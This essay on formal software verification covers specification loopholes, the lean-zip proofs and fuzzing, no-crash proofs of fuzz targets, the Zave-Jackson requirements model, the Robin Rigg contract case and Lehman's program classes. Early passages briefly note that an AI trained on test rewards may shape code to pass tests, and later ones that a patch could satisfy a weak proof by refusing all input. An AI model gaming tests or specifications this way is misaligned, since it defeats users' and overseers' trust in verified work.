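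In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) mostly tries to explain why software without proofs had turned out so much better than researchers had feared twenty years earlier. He cites an analysis by Mackenzie, who traced only ten or so of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors. Hoare repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. Part of Hoare's explanation is that a test of a program is really a test of the methods that produced it. If a team's code passes severe tests the first time, the team probably works carefully, and the code probably handles untested cases correctly too.

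This inference fails if the programmers shaped the code to fit the tests, which is why Hoare suggested choosing the tests at random at the last minute. It is even less reliable for an AI system that learned to program by being rewarded for passing tests. A proof requires no such inference, and in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would prefer AI-written code with a checked proof to code written by hand.

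### A specification for sorting

A programmer who wants to sort a list of whole numbers might write the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 meets this condition. So does one that always returns an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order. A proof kernel would rightly accept a proof that either program is correct under this specification. An automated search for the shortest program that meets it would probably find the empty list very quickly.

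The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as before. For a list of whole numbers, only one output meets both conditions, so any two programs that conform will return the same output for every list. Given 3, 1, 3, for example, they must return 1, 3, 3.

Two sorting programs that meet the same specification can return records in different orders. Suppose a clinic sorts its patients by age, and the list reads Ada (40), Ben (35), Cleo (40). Ben has to come first, but Ada and Cleo can follow in either order. If the original list was in order of arrival, the clinic would presumably want Ada to stay ahead of Cleo. Its specification then also has to require that patients of the same age stay in their original order. Programmers call a sort that does this *stable*.

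That settles the output, but a program that meets the specification may still be too slow to be useful. It could try every rearrangement of the list until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. The specification could limit the number of comparisons, and a proof could show that the program stays within that limit, because the number depends only on the program and its input. Limits on running time or memory are harder to prove, because the amount used also depends on the machine.

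De Moura (2026), in the slides *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming*, suggests that an easy way to describe a program's output completely is to write a slow, simple program and use it as the specification. He wrote a three-line function that changes every item in a tree, a branching data structure. He then asked an AI system for a tail-recursive version, which avoids piling up unfinished calls in memory, and for a proof that it computes the same result. The system wrote about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision.

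The theorem specifies the result for every tree. But the original three-line function also satisfies it, because any function computes the same result as itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the improvement de Moura wanted, and he had to look for it in the code.

### What lean-zip's theorem requires

In February 2026, AI agents produced a much larger verified program. They converted zlib, a widely used compression library in the language C, into Lean. By de Moura's account, the model was a general-purpose one with no special training in theorem proving. Its version passed zlib's test suite, and the model then proved it correct. The result is called lean-zip, and its main theorem amounts to this:

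for all data smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level,
decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data).

One GiB is 1,073,741,824 bytes, and "ok" means the decompressor reports success. In a Hoare triple, the size limit would be the precondition, and getting the same data back would be the postcondition. The number of different files the theorem covers has about 2.6 billion digits.

Anyone who compresses files cares about this property, because a compressor that loses data is worse than none. But the theorem doesn't require any compression. Consider the functions

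compress(data, level) = data
decompress(x) = ok(x).

A proof that decompression always restores the original data does not ensure that compression makes files smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The proof also does not ensure that other programs can read the compressed files. A compressor could flip every bit of its output, and its decompressor could flip them all back. The original data would still be restored, but other programs could not open the compressed file.

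*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Kiran Gopinathan, 2026) describes the agents' other proofs, which cover Deflate, the format of the compressed data; Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes; and CRC32, a checksum used to detect damaged data. A theorem that the compressor always writes valid Deflate would rule out the pair of functions that return their input unchanged, since most files are not valid Deflate.

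It would still not guarantee a smaller file. Deflate allows a compressor to store a block of data uncompressed, as lean-zip does at level 0. The output is then correct but slightly longer than the input, because the format adds some bookkeeping.

No one could prove that a lossless compressor shrinks every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, even counting the empty file. A compressor that shortened them all would have to turn two different files into the same one, and the decompressor could not recover both. A developer who wants to specify good compression therefore has to say which files should get smaller and by how much, and that depends on what sort of files people have.

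This format also had a verified round trip before lean-zip. Senjak (2018) formalised the Deflate standard in Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, and proved that a compression algorithm was the inverse of decompression. The same work discusses difficulties with memory and running time, which a theorem about recovering data does not cover. Senjak calls the formalisation of the standard "well-tested". Testing was sensible because the standard is written in English, and no proof can show that a formal version matches it.

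### Trying to break lean-zip

In April 2026, Gopinathan set a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip. The main method was *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs and checks whether any cause a crash. Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up if it learned that the code had been proved correct. Gopinathan also removed the links to the original C library, which left only Lean code.

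Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the lean-zip library, including compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP archives. It used other tools to detect misuse of memory during the runs. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults.

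One fault was in the module that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file contains a header that gives the size of the compressed data that follows. Claude's fuzzers produced a 156-byte file whose header gave this size as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. Lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary unzip program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the file. Gopinathan writes that the stripped copy was "purely the verified code", but this module had no theorems even in the full version. The fault was outside the specification because nobody had stated any condition for the archive reader to meet.

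The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supplies memory and other services to every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write far more than that into the space. This sort of error can let an attacker take over a machine. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a repair was already pending when Gopinathan published the result.

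A proof about lean-zip could not have caught the runtime fault, since every such proof assumes that the runtime works. But if the agents had proved one more condition, that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, a malicious ZIP file with a false header could not have triggered either fault. The runtime would still have been faulty for other programs.

The clean result for the remaining code comes from 105.8 million runs, which is a lot for one weekend, but there are 4.3 billion different files of just four bytes. The tools were also checking for crashes and misuse of memory, whereas the main theorem is about recovering data. Lean prevents most memory errors by design, whether or not the programmer proves anything, and even the archive reader, which has no theorems, had no memory corruption of its own. The test is therefore good evidence for writing this kind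 of software in Lean, but rather weak evidence of what the proofs added.

The C library has fared worse. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. The fault was present from version 1.2.8, released in 2013, to version 1.3.2.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a verified program is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for the theorem to hold of the running program. For lean-zip, this includes the kernel that checked the proofs, which can have faults like the one in July. It also includes the compilers that turn Lean into C and C into machine code, the runtime, the operating system and the processor.

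Developers can make the trusted base smaller by proving more of it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, describes a hoped-for future in which AI systems write a program together with its proof, and a verified compiler translates the program. The user would have to trust only the specification and the proof checker. That seems a little optimistic, given what Gopinathan found in the runtime and that the program still needs a processor to run on. But the user would no longer have to trust the compiler, which is large and complicated.

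*libshrincs* (2026) is a cryptographic library for Bitcoin, written in C. Its developer used a set of tools for Rocq to prove that the code behaves as its specification requires. A separate proof about the scheme's security uses the same specification. This matters because a security proof for a design is of little use if the code implements something slightly different. Language models wrote most of the proofs under human guidance, and the developer has published a tutorial so that people who have never used Rocq can review the definitions and assumptions.

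In other projects this link is weaker. FlashProve, from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model gave a particular reply. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system has three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that they match. The team supplies a fast C++ program for everyday checking of the cryptographic proofs. A slower one in Lean, which the theorem does cover, agreed with it on every test proof. That agreement is reassuring, but it comes from testing, so Dijkstra's remark applies.

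An announcement can also imply that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2025, Succinct Labs said that it and the security firm Nethermind had partnered to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Cody Gunton later reviewed what the Lean proofs established. They gave strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but there were known limitations, and gaps that nobody had noticed until shortly before Gunton wrote.

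### Complete specifications and single properties

Before language models could write proofs, the best-known verified programs had specifications that covered nearly everything they were supposed to do. One was seL4 (2009), the core of an operating system, which shares memory and processor time among other programs. Its developers described abstractly how it should respond to every request, and proved that the C code never does anything the description does not allow. Another was CompCert, a C compiler. Its theorem is, roughly, that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. Both programs have *complete functional specifications*, which cover what a program may do with every permitted input. Neither specification limits running time, and the original proof of seL4 assumed that the C compiler and the hardware worked.

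*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the work of verifying seL4 at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and CompCert at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, and gives such effort as a reason so little software is verified.

Writing proofs has since become much faster. The essay's author had Claude write a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. But the prompt could be short because Claude had an existing theorem and method to copy, and most software has no such theorem. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, that the startups now hoping to verify ordinary applications face the same problem, because somebody first has to specify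 how each application should behave.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem got around this by proving one modest property of many programs instead of specifying everything each program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that has fuzzed open-source software for years. Each library comes with fuzz tests, small programs that pass the fuzzer's data to part of the library. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications.

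Each proof shows that a test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by a programmer). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the other limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs, or about two per library. Each program is single-threaded, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. The guarantee doesn't cover parts of a library that the test never reaches, or the same library running on the ARM chip in a phone.

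Two groups are therefore responsible for these properties, and nobody had to write down what an image decoder or an XML parser is for. The people who wrote the fuzz tests, often years earlier and for another purpose, chose which parts of each library to examine and which assertions to include. Anthropic and Theorem chose to reuse those tests, and set the size limit and the model of the machine.

That saving made the scale possible. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine, and a typical proof was some 600,000 lines long. The line counts are not really comparable with those for seL4, because proofs about machine code are verbose. Even so, it is a remarkable change from 20 person-years for one program.

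The project also found faults that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small files to save time, so they would be very unlikely to generate that one, but a proof about every input has to cover it.

Freedom from crashes is still a very weak specification for a library. A program that ignores its input and exits would meet it, just as the empty list met the careless specification for sorting. This matters little for code that already existed, because its programmers were trying to write a working decoder, not to satisfy a theorem. It matters more where Claude patched some of the faults it found and then proved the patched version safe, because a patch that made the decoder refuse every image would also have stopped the crashes. Somebody has to read the patch or run the library's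 ordinary tests to rule that out.

A program can also give wrong answers without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on *logic bugs*, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often an unwritten one. Anthropic's researchers took 21 such bugs from four libraries, including the database SQLite, and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. The model had to find an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

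When the model had only the code, fuzzing found none of the 21 bugs, code review found 11, and informal proofs, in which the model reasons about correctness without a proof checker, found eight. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey, fuzzing found one bug, code review found 20, and informal proofs found all 21.

Newer Claude models had memorized many of the older bugs during training, so the totals may overstate their ability. But the researchers tested the same model with and without the rules, and memorization alone would not explain such a large improvement. A bigger reservation is that the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke. A complete specification for SQLite would contain a huge number of rules, nearly all of which the code already satisfies, and a model would have to check them one by one. The researchers could choose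 the right rule because someone had already found and fixed each bug.

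## Conformance to a specification and fitness for purpose

A proof can show that a program obeys a rule, but people who pay for software rarely want the rule for its own sake. A railway company that orders a controller for a level crossing wants the gate to be down when a train comes through. The controller only receives signals from the track and switches a motor on and off, so whether the gate is down in time also depends on the motor, the gate and the trains. In the 1990s two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, described how a program and its surroundings together produce the result the customer wants, and researchers who study software requirements still use their model.

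### Assumptions, specifications and requirements

A *requirement* is a condition the user wants to hold in the world, such as the gate being down. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world, such as the travel times on the road map in the earlier example. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", separates the two by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are in the indicative and describe how the world is with or without the software. Requirements are in the optative, the mood of wishes, and describe how the customer wants the world to be because of the software. A specification is also a wish, but programmers can carry it out directly because it concerns only what the machine can sense or control.

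If K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the model is

K, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be derived from K and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of teaching slides, apply this to the level crossing:

- R: whenever a train is in the crossing, the gate is down.
- S: when an approaching train is 200 metres away, lower the gate.
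- K: the gate comes down within 10 seconds, and trains travel at less than 20 metres a second.

A train travelling at less than 20 metres a second needs more than 10 seconds to cover 200 metres, and by then the gate is down. So K and S together imply R. R does not follow from S alone, because S contains nothing about the speed of trains or gates.

The company has four separate things to find out, and only two of them are matters of proof:

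| Claim | How someone can settle it |
|---|---|
| The controller meets S | By proof, from the program and S |
| K and S together entail R | By proof, from the three statements |
| K is true | By observing trains and gates |
| R is what the company wants | By asking people, and thinking about what they forgot |

Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence. They also doubt that R is good enough here. A car may already be on the tracks when the gate starts to come down, and R would still hold if the car were trapped inside.

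The controller's trusted base, including its compiler and processor, belongs in K too.

If K is false, the derivation is still valid but no longer shows that R holds. R may hold anyway. Suppose a train approaches at 25 metres a second, faster than K allows, and arrives in eight seconds. If the gate comes down in six seconds, it closes in time, but on a cold day it might take nine. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds the condition that K and S must be consistent with each other. Otherwise one could derive any requirement from them, just as one can prove anything from a contradiction in Lean.

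### When the assumption fails

Jackson's best-known example is an aircraft that overshot a runway because its software would not let the pilot engage reverse thrust. Godfrey and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such software as a chain:

- S: reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheel sensors detect pulses.
- K: the sensors detect pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- K: the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
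- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The derivation is valid. But on a wet runway the tyres can skim over a film of water, so the aircraft moves without its wheels turning. The sensors then detect no pulses, and the software, as S requires, withholds reverse thrust when the pilot needs it. Van Lamsweerde thinks an assumption of this kind may have contributed to the Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw.

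More testing against S would not have helped. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. He imagines a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Someone who asks when else an engine might speed up may remember that the air conditioning can cause it on hot days. The designers could then have the driver release the handbrake with a button instead.

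A change like that replaces one assumption with a safer one. Designers can also shrink K by having the machine do more. A traffic light that never shows green in both directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it. Godfrey and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, adding steel walls that pop up on red. The designers would then no longer need to assume that drivers obey the signal, but they would still need to assume that the walls and the power supply work.

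Zave summarizes the 1997 paper as saying that the environment is the only thing that matters about requirements. That slightly overstates the point, since S has to hold as well, but it explains why a certificate of conformance, however good, covers only part of what a customer wants to know.

### The foundations at Robin Rigg

A contract can include K, S and R, and somebody has to pay if K turns out to be false. The energy company E.ON hired the Danish contractor MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations of 60 wind turbines at Robin Rigg, offshore between England and Scotland. Each turbine stood on a steel pile a little over four metres across. A steel cylinder of about 120 tonnes, called the transition piece, fitted over the top of the pile, and grout filled the gap between them. Friction between the grout and the steel had to keep the cylinder and the turbine above it from sliding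 down.

E.ON required the design to follow J101, an international standard from the Norwegian certification body Det Norske Veritas (DNV). J101 contained an equation for the strength of such a joint. One of its inputs, δ, was the height of the tiny bumps on the steel, and a note set it at 0.00037 times the outer radius of the pile, or about three-quarters of a millimetre for these piles. The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), describes the value as wrong by a factor of about ten. The real bumps were much smaller, so anyone who used the equation would substantially overestimate the strength of the joint.

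The contractor used DNV's equation. The result showed more than enough strength, so the designers left out shear keys, which are ridges on the steel that lock into the grout. As the project's certifying authority, DNV also evaluated and approved the design and issued statements of conformity, presumably with the same value of δ in mind. Lord Neuberger's judgment of the same name (2017) gives the dates. The contractor finished in February 2009. That year, similar joints without shear keys began to slip at Egmond aan Zee, a Dutch wind farm. DNV rechecked its equation, found the error and warned the industry in September. In April 2010 the transition pieces at Robin Rigg began sliding down their piles. E.ON and the contractor put off the legal argument until they had found a way to repair the joints, and they agreed on a cost of €26.25 million.

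In Zave and Jackson's terms:

- R: the foundations last 20 years without planned replacement.
- S: the design follows J101, including its value of δ.
- K: joints designed in this way are as strong in the sea as J101's equation predicts.

S held, K was false, and R failed. The parts of K about waves and corrosion caused no trouble here. DNV could correctly certify that the design followed J101, because following the standard meant using its number, whether or not that number was true of any steel. An independent reviewer with the same document would have reached the same result. The evidence against K came from another wind farm.

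### Three decisions about one paragraph

E.ON's technical requirements contained both S and R in the same paragraph. One part required the contractor to prepare the detailed design in accordance with J101. The next required that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The courts had to decide whether the contractor had promised to follow the standard, to achieve the result, or both.

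In 2014 the High Court found that the contractor had not been negligent but was still liable. The main contract required the works to be fit for their purpose and defined fitness by reference to E.ON's requirements, which included the 20 years.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2015. Lord Justice Jackson accepted that the sentence, read only with the other technical requirements, looked like a 20-year warranty. But he thought it conflicted with the rest of the contract and called it "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation. According to Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* (2017), the court also noted that people in the industry generally knew that compliance with J101 did not guarantee 20 years of operation.

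The Supreme Court unanimously restored the High Court's decision in August 2017, so the contractor had to pay the bill. Lord Neuberger noted that E.ON had described its technical requirements as a minimum and had made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed something stricter. Where two of those requirements set different standards, the stricter one therefore applied. He would have reached the same result without that wording, because the contractor would not have breached the contract by using a smaller δ.

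This reasoning is logically as well as legally sound, because two conditions conflict only if no deliverable can meet both. A stronger joint, with shear keys for example, could have followed J101 and still lasted. The contractor's design was one of many that met S, but it did not meet R.

Some of the older cases Neuberger cited were harsher. In 1885 a Scottish court heard a case about builders who had agreed to make a ship that followed an approved model and could carry 1,800 tons. The builders argued that no ship of that model could carry that much, but they lost because they had promised that it would. In 1886 an English court reached a similar result about cast-iron cylinders with a flaw that the customer's own plan made unavoidable. Neuberger concluded from these cases that courts are generally inclined to hold a contractor to the promised result, even if the customer chose the design.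 He allowed that in other contracts the promise might cover only the parts of the design that the customer had left open.

There was also some doubt about whether R required the foundations to actually last 20 years or required a design fit to make them last that long. The target in J101 was a yearly chance of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At the higher rate, a single foundation has about a 0.2 per cent chance of failing within 20 years. With 60 foundations, the chance of at least one failure is about 11 per cent if they fail independently. If the contractor had promised an actual lifetime, it could have been in breach even though J101 was correct and everyone had followed it. Neuberger leaned towards the reading about design but did not have to choose, because the foundations did not meet R on either reading.

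That reading turns R into a property of the design, but a reader can't check it from the drawings and J101 alone, because the chance that a joint slips depends on how rough the steel really is. With measurements as well, an engineer can estimate that chance without waiting 20 years. The contract also avoided a 20-year wait, by barring nearly all claims about defects that appeared more than 24 months after handover. The slipping began about 14 months after the contractor finished.

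### Who carries the risk

E.ON won because of the terms of its contract. When a contract makes no explicit promise about a purpose, the law sometimes implies one, depending largely on who chose S.

Under section 14(3) of the UK Sale of Goods Act 1979, if a buyer tells a business seller what the goods are for, the goods must be reasonably fit for that purpose. The rule does not apply if the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgement, or if relying on it was unreasonable. Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, has a similar rule that applies only if the seller has reason to know both the particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller to choose suitable goods. In an example from the Code's official comments, people ordinarily use shoes for walking, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing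 mountains. Both laws cover the ordinary purposes of goods in separate provisions, a division close to von Wright's distinction between being good of its kind and being good for something.

The distinction between K, S and R explains the reliance test. A customer who describes the mountain and asks for suitable shoes gives the seller R, and the seller needs to know about rock, ice and rubber soles to choose S. A customer who orders a pair by catalogue number has already chosen S, and can reasonably expect to receive that pair and no more.

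Hill Dickinson's 2017 article on the E.ON case describes a dispute of this kind from 1996. A contractor preparing a site in Rotherham used steel slag, one of the materials listed in the contract, to fill the ground under a building. The slag expanded and damaged the concrete floor. Neither side had known it would. The Court of Appeal found that the customer had not relied on the contractor's skill or judgement in this matter, so the contractor was not liable.

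American construction law protects builders more strongly, under *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and the government's plans required him to move a sewer that crossed the site. He built the new section exactly as the plans prescribed. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation. A connecting sewer contained a dam that was not on the plans. The government insisted that Spearin repair the damage at his own expense, and cancelled the contract when he refused. The US Supreme Court decided in his favour, holding that an owner who requires a builder to follow the owner's plans impliedly warrants that they are adequate. A general clause requiring the builder to inspect the site and check the plans does not shift that risk.

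So the owner carried the risk that K was false in *Spearin*, while the contractor carried it at Robin Rigg. The facts partly explain the difference. The government had designed the sewer, and Spearin only had to build it. MT Højgaard produced its own detailed design, decided to leave out the shear keys, and had a duty to notice where the minimum requirements were not enough. It had also expressly agreed to the 20 years, so E.ON did not need to prove reliance or ask a court to imply a warranty.

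In the English case *Thorn v London* (1876), a contractor rebuilding Blackfriars Bridge found that the specified iron caissons (chambers for building the piers under water) did not work. The House of Lords refused to imply a warranty from the owner that they would work. In 1966 the Supreme Court of Canada likewise held a roofing contractor to its guarantee of a weathertight roof, and rejected a New York decision that would have limited the guarantee to what the customer's plans allowed.

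American courts often distinguish *design specifications*, which tell the builder how to do the work, from *performance specifications*, which state the result. *Spearin* protects builders who follow a design specification but offers little protection to those who fail to meet a performance specification. E.ON's paragraph contained one of each, so an American court might have found it as awkward as the English courts did.

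None of this required the contractor to be careless. J101 was the normal standard, and the contractor had no particular reason to suspect a number in it. But the repair still cost €26.25 million, and a contractor that promises R agrees to pay if K is false. It can raise its price to cover that risk, or decline it. The law firm CMS, in *MT Højgaard*, suggests that contractors add a clause under which no technical schedule can demand more than reasonable skill and care. Customers can also buy conformance alone and take the risk themselves, which is sensible if they know more about K than the seller does.

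### Lehman's classes of program

The value of δ was wrong from the day DNV published it. With software, K is often true at first and becomes false later. Meir Lehman, who had studied the development of IBM's operating systems in the late 1960s, thought this happened to nearly all software that people use for practical purposes. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, divided programs into three classes according to how people judge them:

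| Class | Example | What people compare it with | Does using the program change that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-type | Sorting routine | Its specification | No |
| P-type | Weather model | The actual weather | No |
| E-type | Trading system | Its results in the market | Yes |

An *S-type* program solves a problem that somebody has stated completely. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) gives Lehman's example of finding the lowest common multiple of two integers. The sorting routine from the previous section is also S-type, once its specification requires an ascending rearrangement of the input. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) call any property that the specification leaves out a "don't care". The order of clinic patients who are the same age is one such property.

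A *P-type* program solves a real problem approximately. Chess was one of Lehman's examples. The rules are exact, and in principle a program could find the best move by following every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games, so programmers have to use shortcuts. Weather forecasting is similar. Meteorologists know the equations for moving air quite well, but cannot measure all of the atmosphere or solve the equations exactly. They could specify a grid, a time step and a method of calculation, and prove that a program follows them. If the program then forecasts sunshine and it rains, they still have to change the model, even though the program meets its specification.

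An *E-type* program automates some human activity and becomes part of the world it deals with. Suppose a firm notices that shares which fall 2 per cent in the morning usually regain 0.5 per cent between noon and the close. It specifies a program that buys such shares at noon and sells them at the close. Trading costs 0.1 per cent, so the firm expects to make 0.4 per cent each time. Other firms notice the same pattern and write similar programs. Their combined purchases push up the noon price by 0.4 per cent, and the remaining rise of 0.1 per cent only covers the costs. The program still places every order as its specification requires, but the assumption about afternoon prices stopped being true once people began to rely on it.

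In the notation of the first section, the state of the world w is independent of x for a weather forecast but depends on x for a trading system. A user can therefore judge a weather model fairly by comparing its output with old records that its developers did not use to build it. Old prices are weaker evidence about a trading system, because they don't reflect the effect of its own trades.

The classes describe how programs are used as much as the programs themselves. A weather forecast affects what people do, even though it does not affect the storm. If a city uses the weather model to decide when to evacuate, and judges the whole arrangement by how many people get hurt, the arrangement is an E-type system containing a P-type program. Lehman later stopped using the P class and, as Lehman and Ramil explain, widened the E class to cover any program that addresses a real-world problem, which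 would include both the weather model and the trading system. The older division is more useful for judging work by its consequences, because it separates programs that can be wrong about the world from programs that also change it.

*Software Maintenance*, a set of lecture slides by Easterbrook (2001), summarises the tests of acceptance for three types of program. An S-type program must be correct according to its specification, and a P-type program must provide an acceptable solution. Acceptance of an E-type program depends entirely on opinion and judgement. That seems too strong for the trading system, which either makes money or doesn't, although people can still disagree about how much risk it should take.

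### How fitness decays

The result of check(s, x) stays the same from year to year, but fitness for purpose also depends on K and R, which can both change.

Suppose the railway company improves its track and lets trains run at 30 metres a second. A train now covers the last 200 metres in 6.7 seconds and reaches the crossing more than three seconds before the gate is down. The track improvement has made K false, although the controller is unchanged and the proof that it meets S is still valid.

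Users can also change what they want. The clinic that sorted its patients by age may decide to see the most urgent cases first. Its routine will still sort correctly by age, but the staff will stop using it.

Installing the software can itself cause such changes. Godfrey and German, in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, quote Lehman's remark that the environment changes "the moment you install that program". Staff learn new habits, rely on the program for work they used to do by hand, and ask for features they had not imagined. Lehman therefore doubted that anyone could completely specify an E-type program in advance. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) attributes to Zave and Jackson the more hopeful view that requirements engineering is complete once someone has found a suitable K and S. The two views are compatible if "complete" means complete for the time being.

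Spending on software suggests how much of this change there is. Lehman reported that about 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance, by which he meant all changes after the first version. In a textbook breakdown reproduced in Easterbrook's slides, fixing faults accounts for about a fifth of maintenance work, adapting to new hardware and other software for a quarter, and improvements that users wanted for 43 per cent. The figures are old, and these improvements may include things that the first version should have had. But the figures suggest that most maintenance had little to do with programs failing to meet their specifications.

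Lehman turned his observations into a series of "laws". Godfrey and German mention criticism of their empirical basis, and recent studies that cast doubt on the ones about steady rates of work and growth. Open-source projects, for example, release new versions much less regularly than IBM did. The law relevant here is that software in practical use becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it, and this law does not depend on such regularity.

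A 2020 commentary with the same title as Lehman's paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, quotes his conclusion that an E-type program may be "formally correct but useless". Such a program may also violate its specification and still be quite satisfactory. A controller that lowers the gate when the train is 310 metres away violates the specification S, which requires 200 metres. But after the company raises the speed limit, that controller keeps the crossing safe, while the one that meets S does not.

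Lehman still saw a large place for formal methods. He argued that engineers can always divide a P-type or E-type system into smaller modules until each one is S-type. In a trading system, for example, they could specify the routines that sort orders, add up fees and convert currencies, and prove each one correct. Lehman and Ramil call such programs the bricks of larger systems, but add that the programs take on E-type characteristics once the system is in use. A routine that converts currencies to two decimal places may suit the firm until it starts to trade in yen, which uses no decimal places, or in Kuwaiti dinars, which use three.

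*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies Zave and Jackson's model to machine learning and finds the same pattern. A system can fail its users while its specification appears correct, because someone left an assumption about the environment unstated or because the environment changed. Godfrey and colleagues see a further difficulty in machine learning, where S becomes informal too. Developers train a system on examples and may have no exact statement of what it should do with a new input.

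For ordinary software, a written record of K makes the decay easier to manage. Van Lamsweerde recommends recording which specifications depend on which assumptions, so that engineers know what to revise when an assumption stops being true. At the level crossing, if trains now travel at up to 30 metres a second and the gate still takes 10 seconds to lower, the controller must start lowering it when the train is at least 300 metres away. The engineers can prove that the new program meets the new specification just as they did before, provided that someone tells them about the faster trains.

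## Whether choosing a specification is a judgement about consequences

The engineers at the level crossing can prove that a controller lowers the gate when a train is 300 metres away, but somebody first has to choose that distance by thinking about trains, gates and people in cars. So a client who asks only for conformance may still depend on a judgement about consequences, made by whoever wrote the specification.

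Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A deliverable conforms, or fails to conform, only relative to a specification.
2. Every deliverable meets some specifications and fails others, so conformance alone ranks nothing.
3. Choosing one specification to use needs a reason.
4. That reason is what meeting the specification will bring about.

If all four are true, the judgement about consequences has moved to whoever chose the specification.

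### Correct relative to what

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported the rising moon as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because designers who had not thought of the moon would have had no reason to include it in the specification.

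Smith argues that a correctness proof compares two formal descriptions of much the same kind, a program and a specification. He proposed calling the result "relative consistency", and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness. When the two descriptions disagree, the mismatch does not show which is wrong, and in practice people usually adjust both. Jones (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, says more rudely that programmers write two programs and nominate one as the specification, which then counts as correct because they nominated it.

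A day earlier on the same list, Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, had described the extreme case of this relativity. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin meant this to refute the philosopher James Fetzer, who had argued in *Program verification* (1988) that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. Algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, but a program running on a machine is part of the physical world, where Fetzer thought deductive proof did not apply.

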